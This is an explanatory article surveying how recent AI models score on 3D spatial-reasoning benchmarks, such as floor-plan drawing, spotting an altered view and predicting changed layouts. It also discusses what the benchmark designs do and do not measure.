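Molmo 3's results in robot control are closer to a test of transfer. As the basis for a robot controller, the 4-billion-parameter version matched Qwen models of similar size on standard manipulation tasks and outperformed them on more spatially demanding ones. But the models differ in much more than their 3D training. Ai2 also reports that performance fell when the model wrote coordinates as text instead of using its special pointing tokens, but that comparison concerns how the model indicates a location. To measure the effect of the 3D supervision, researchers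 would have to train a second copy on the same images with ordinary captions instead of 3D annotations.

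## How current models do on unfamiliar 3D tasks

Most of the training experiments so far used open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they can't show what the largest models can do. Several benchmarks from 2026 test the largest models on 3D tasks unlike most of what they were trained on. The best model now draws floor plans from photographs about as well as people do. But most models do worse than random guessing when asked which of four pictures contradicts the other three.

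### Floor plans from photographs

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent receives about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan with the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. It works through 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next. Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, *Blueprint-Bench*, and argued that models have seen similar photographs in training but need real spatial ability to reconstruct a layout from them.

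The score depends mainly on which rooms connect. Half of it is the Jaccard similarity between the drawn plan and the true one:

similarity = connections in both plans / connections in either plan

Suppose a hall opens onto a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom, but the agent's plan connects the bathroom to the bedroom instead of the hall. Three connections appear in both plans and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. The rest of the score compares the number of doors in each room (20%), how densely the rooms are connected (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and orientation (5%). Andon Labs rescales the total so that a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

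In late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest among the models at 0.586, the same as the human score. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497. GPT-5.5, which was among the leaders when the benchmark came out in May, scored 0.362.

People drew only 12 of the 50 apartments, so their tie with the model is approximate. The tie also doesn't show that the model understands 3D layout as well as people do. The scoring ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirrored plan can get full marks, and none of its six parts measures room size. An agent could also beat the random baseline by assuming that bathrooms usually open off a hall. A blind test would show how much of the score comes from such expectations.

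### One altered picture among four

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, built a test that depends more on exact positions and viewpoints. Each of its 1,000 questions has four computer-generated pictures of a room from different camera positions. One picture shows the room after the researchers changed something in it. The model has to pick that picture and explain its choice.

In one question, pictures B and D show a basketball, while A and C don't. The spot where the ball should be is empty in A but out of view in C, so only A contradicts the other pictures, and A is the answer. A model that only lists the objects in each picture can't tell A from C.

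People chose correctly 83.3% of the time, with one person answering each question. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%, and the other five models scored between 14.3% and 24.2%. The table gives accuracy in per cent by type of change.

| Change | Questions | GPT-6 Astra Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 101 | 92.1 | 58.4 | 97.0 |
| Object's identity or appearance changed | 101 | 83.2 | 56.4 | 97.0 |
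| Room mirrored | 101 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 95.0 |
| Object removed | 101 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 98.0 |
| Object moved | 250 | 27.2 | 14.4 | 71.6 |
| Object rotated | 346 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 76.0 |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. GPT-6 Astra Pro got about 75% right on the first four types and 16% on questions about moved and rotated objects, which make up 60% of the benchmark. Its weakness with rotation is consistent with *Theory of Space*, where earlier models had trouble telling which way objects face.

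Random guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores 7% must be choosing wrong pictures systematically. Cao and colleagues designed many of the unaltered pictures to look different from the rest, for example by hiding an object or bringing new ones into view. In a pilot study, models wrongly chose these pictures far more often than the other unaltered ones. Looking unusual is a poor guide to the answer. When 17 vision encoders each picked the picture least similar to the other three, they scored between 16.9% and 21.7%.

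In another pilot test, the researchers replaced the misleading picture with a clear frontal view. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered every question about swapped and removed objects correctly, and its accuracy on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. The model can recognise most of these changes when it can compare views directly, but it has more trouble when it must first work out how two distant viewpoints relate.

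The models also got some answers right by luck. Human reviewers, helped by AI screening, found that 29.5% of the six models' correct answers lacked a valid and sufficient explanation. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 34.9% when only correct answers with such an explanation were counted.

### Prompts, camera data and training

Cao and colleagues then tried several kinds of help on 100 of the questions. They used GPT-6 Astra Pro for the prompts and GPT-6 Astra with software tools for the 3D reconstruction. The last column counts only correct answers with a valid explanation.

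| Help given | Correct | Correct and explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 |
| Advice on comparing views | 40 | 23 |
| The advice, plus describing the scene first | 37 | 29 |
| A list of the six kinds of change | 44 | 32 |
| The advice and the list | 48 | 34 |
| A 3D reconstruction | 47 | 34 |
| The advice and the true camera data | 61 | 48 |

The first row overstates the gains. The researchers chose 76 questions that the model had got wrong and didn't rerun the original prompt. The model would probably have got some of them right on a second attempt without any help.

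The effect of the camera data is easier to judge, because the advice was the same with and without it. Giving the model each camera's position, direction and lens settings raised the number of correct answers from 40 to 61. On questions about moved objects, correct answers rose from 4 to 14 out of 20, all with valid explanations, so much of the difficulty there was probably working out where the cameras stood. With the reconstruction, for which the model had to estimate the geometry itself, it solved only 3 of those 20 questions. The camera data helped less with rotated objects, where correct answers rose from 3 to 7 out of 18.

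Fine-tuning helped a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers trained it on 700 questions, each with its pictures in four different orders, and tested it on 201 questions set in other rooms. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training | All questions | Moved | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Correct answers only | 33.3 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| Answers with explanations | 41.8 | 31.4 | 58.2 |

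Training with explanations nearly doubled accuracy in unseen rooms. The vision encoder was frozen, as in *Render to Reason*, so the gain came from better use of the visual features it already produced.

Still, a model could score 33.3% by learning only to reject one misleading picture per question and guessing among the other three. The result of training with explanations is harder to account for this way, especially on rotation. But the difference between the two kinds of training could be chance (p = 0.064), and the trained model was unstable. When the researchers showed the same pictures in four different orders, it got only 11.9% of questions right in all four. The test rooms were new, but they came from the same simulators and contained the same six kinds of change, so the test measured transfer to new scenes, not to new tasks.

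### Predicting a layout that no picture shows

Some tasks require a model to update a layout in its reasoning. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Zhejiang University, contains 3,862 questions about 182 scanned real rooms. Some questions are about the room as photographed. Others describe a change, such as moving one object or turning the whole layout, and ask about the result without showing it. People scored 87.2%, and the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. The researchers didn't test GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the best current models may do better.

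Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 67% on unchanged rooms, 45.3% after one object changed and 69.4% after the whole room rotated. Rotating the whole room may be easier to handle because the objects keep their positions relative to each other. For example, a lamp on a chair's left side is still on that side after the room rotates.

Six models with special spatial training, including SpaceR, SpatialLadder and SenseNova-SI, scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, where random guessing would score 25.9%. Every general model scored higher. On questions about an object's own viewpoint after the whole room turned, five of the six scored 12.5% or less, below the 31.6% expected from guessing. They may have turned the answer along with the room, though it should have stayed the same. The comparison doesn't show that special training did harm, because many of the general models are newer or larger, and Li and colleagues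 didn't test the models the specialised ones were built from.

The most useful experiment for separating the causes of failure gave six of the models the room's 3D data as text. On average, accuracy rose by 30.7 points for the proprietary models and 10.9 for the general open ones, and fell by 3.3 for the specialised ones. The proprietary models could evidently carry out many of the changes once they had the layout, so much of their difficulty was in recovering it from photographs. Generated pictures of the changed room helped much less, partly because the image generators distorted or left out objects.

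Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B on similar questions about other rooms raised its score from 34.0% to 65.7%, above every untrained model. Its average on six other benchmarks rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%. On one of the six, SpartQA, which consists of written spatial questions, its score rose by 6.0 points. This is a rare case of training on questions about pictures improving a text-only spatial score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of data lowered the SpartQA score by 2.4 points.

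The best models appear more capable on a newer benchmark of the same ability. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows models one image, describes how an object would move, and asks about the scene after the move. Accuracy is in per cent.

| | Real tabletops | Simulated homes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 60.2 |
| People | 77.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on simulated homes | 59.6 | 76.3 |
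| Guessing | 37.6 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra scored clearly higher than people on the tabletop questions and slightly lower on the home questions, though the human score for homes comes from only 120 answers. In the homes, it answered 98.0% of the left-or-right questions correctly, but only 39.7% of the questions about counting nearby objects. On the tabletops, it scored just 3.1 points lower when it had to imagine the movement than when it saw the outcome.

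Liu and colleagues also found that training in simulation improved Qwen3-VL-8B's score on real images by 16.9 points. Its accuracy at naming the three closest objects rose from 7.9% to 58.0%, but its accuracy at counting nearby objects fell from 38.2% to 29.5%.

### How many errors come from perception

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the companies Scale AI and Elorian, contains 522 questions about photographs and videos that people can answer without calculation or special knowledge, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. Models answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list. On the physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.9%. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored 5.5%, so guessing explains very little of its score. On the whole benchmark, Scale Labs now lists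 Gemini 4 Argon first among models with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faces, 41% to failing to infer something the picture didn't show, and 5% to faulty logic. On questions about whether someone could reach something or get through to it, 56% of the errors were misjudgements of size or fit.

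*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share on an easier test. It gave 18 models 544 simple questions and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for another 23%. The 73% isn't just a result of how many questions include an image, since only 58% do. An AI model assigned the causes, but a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

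Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbol tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. Many of the visual questions are about colours, charts or printed text, so the 73% measures general perception rather than 3D understanding.

### Why the scores differ so much

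Part of the difference comes from how the benchmarks score answers. An agent in Blueprint-Bench 2 can get full marks for a mirrored floor plan, while *Same Space or Not* includes mirrored rooms among the changes a model must detect. A floor plan also earns partial credit when most of its connections are right. Misjudging a chair's orientation doesn't lower the floor plan's score, but it makes a model fail a question about a rotated chair.

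Tools and practice on similar tasks probably matter too. The floor-plan agents can use what they learned from earlier apartments, whereas Cao and colleagues gave each model one attempt per question and no examples. Guo and colleagues measured the effect of tools by letting four models work as agents that could, for instance, zoom in on part of an image. Accuracy rose by 4.9 to 20.5 points, and failures fell from 944 to 759. But the models mistook things that overlap in the picture for things lined up in space almost as often as before (101 times, down from 102). Zooming in on a photograph reveals small details but adds no information about depth.

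The choice of questions can also widen the gap between models and people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their selection models had failed and at least three out of four people had solved. Human accuracy was 80.3% on the candidate questions and 90.8% on those they kept. Guo and colleagues kept only the 15.1% of their questions whose answers every reviewer accepted, which also favours a high human score. Cao and colleagues used models' mistakes in the pilot study to design their misleading pictures, although they fixed the final questions before testing anyone on them.

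A test built from questions that older models failed can quickly become easy for newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues therefore also required models to answer each of four similar questions correctly four times in a row. A model with a 98% chance of being right each time and independent errors would pass only 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). On the spatial questions, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.1% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon, which matched people at floor plans, passed 73.1%.
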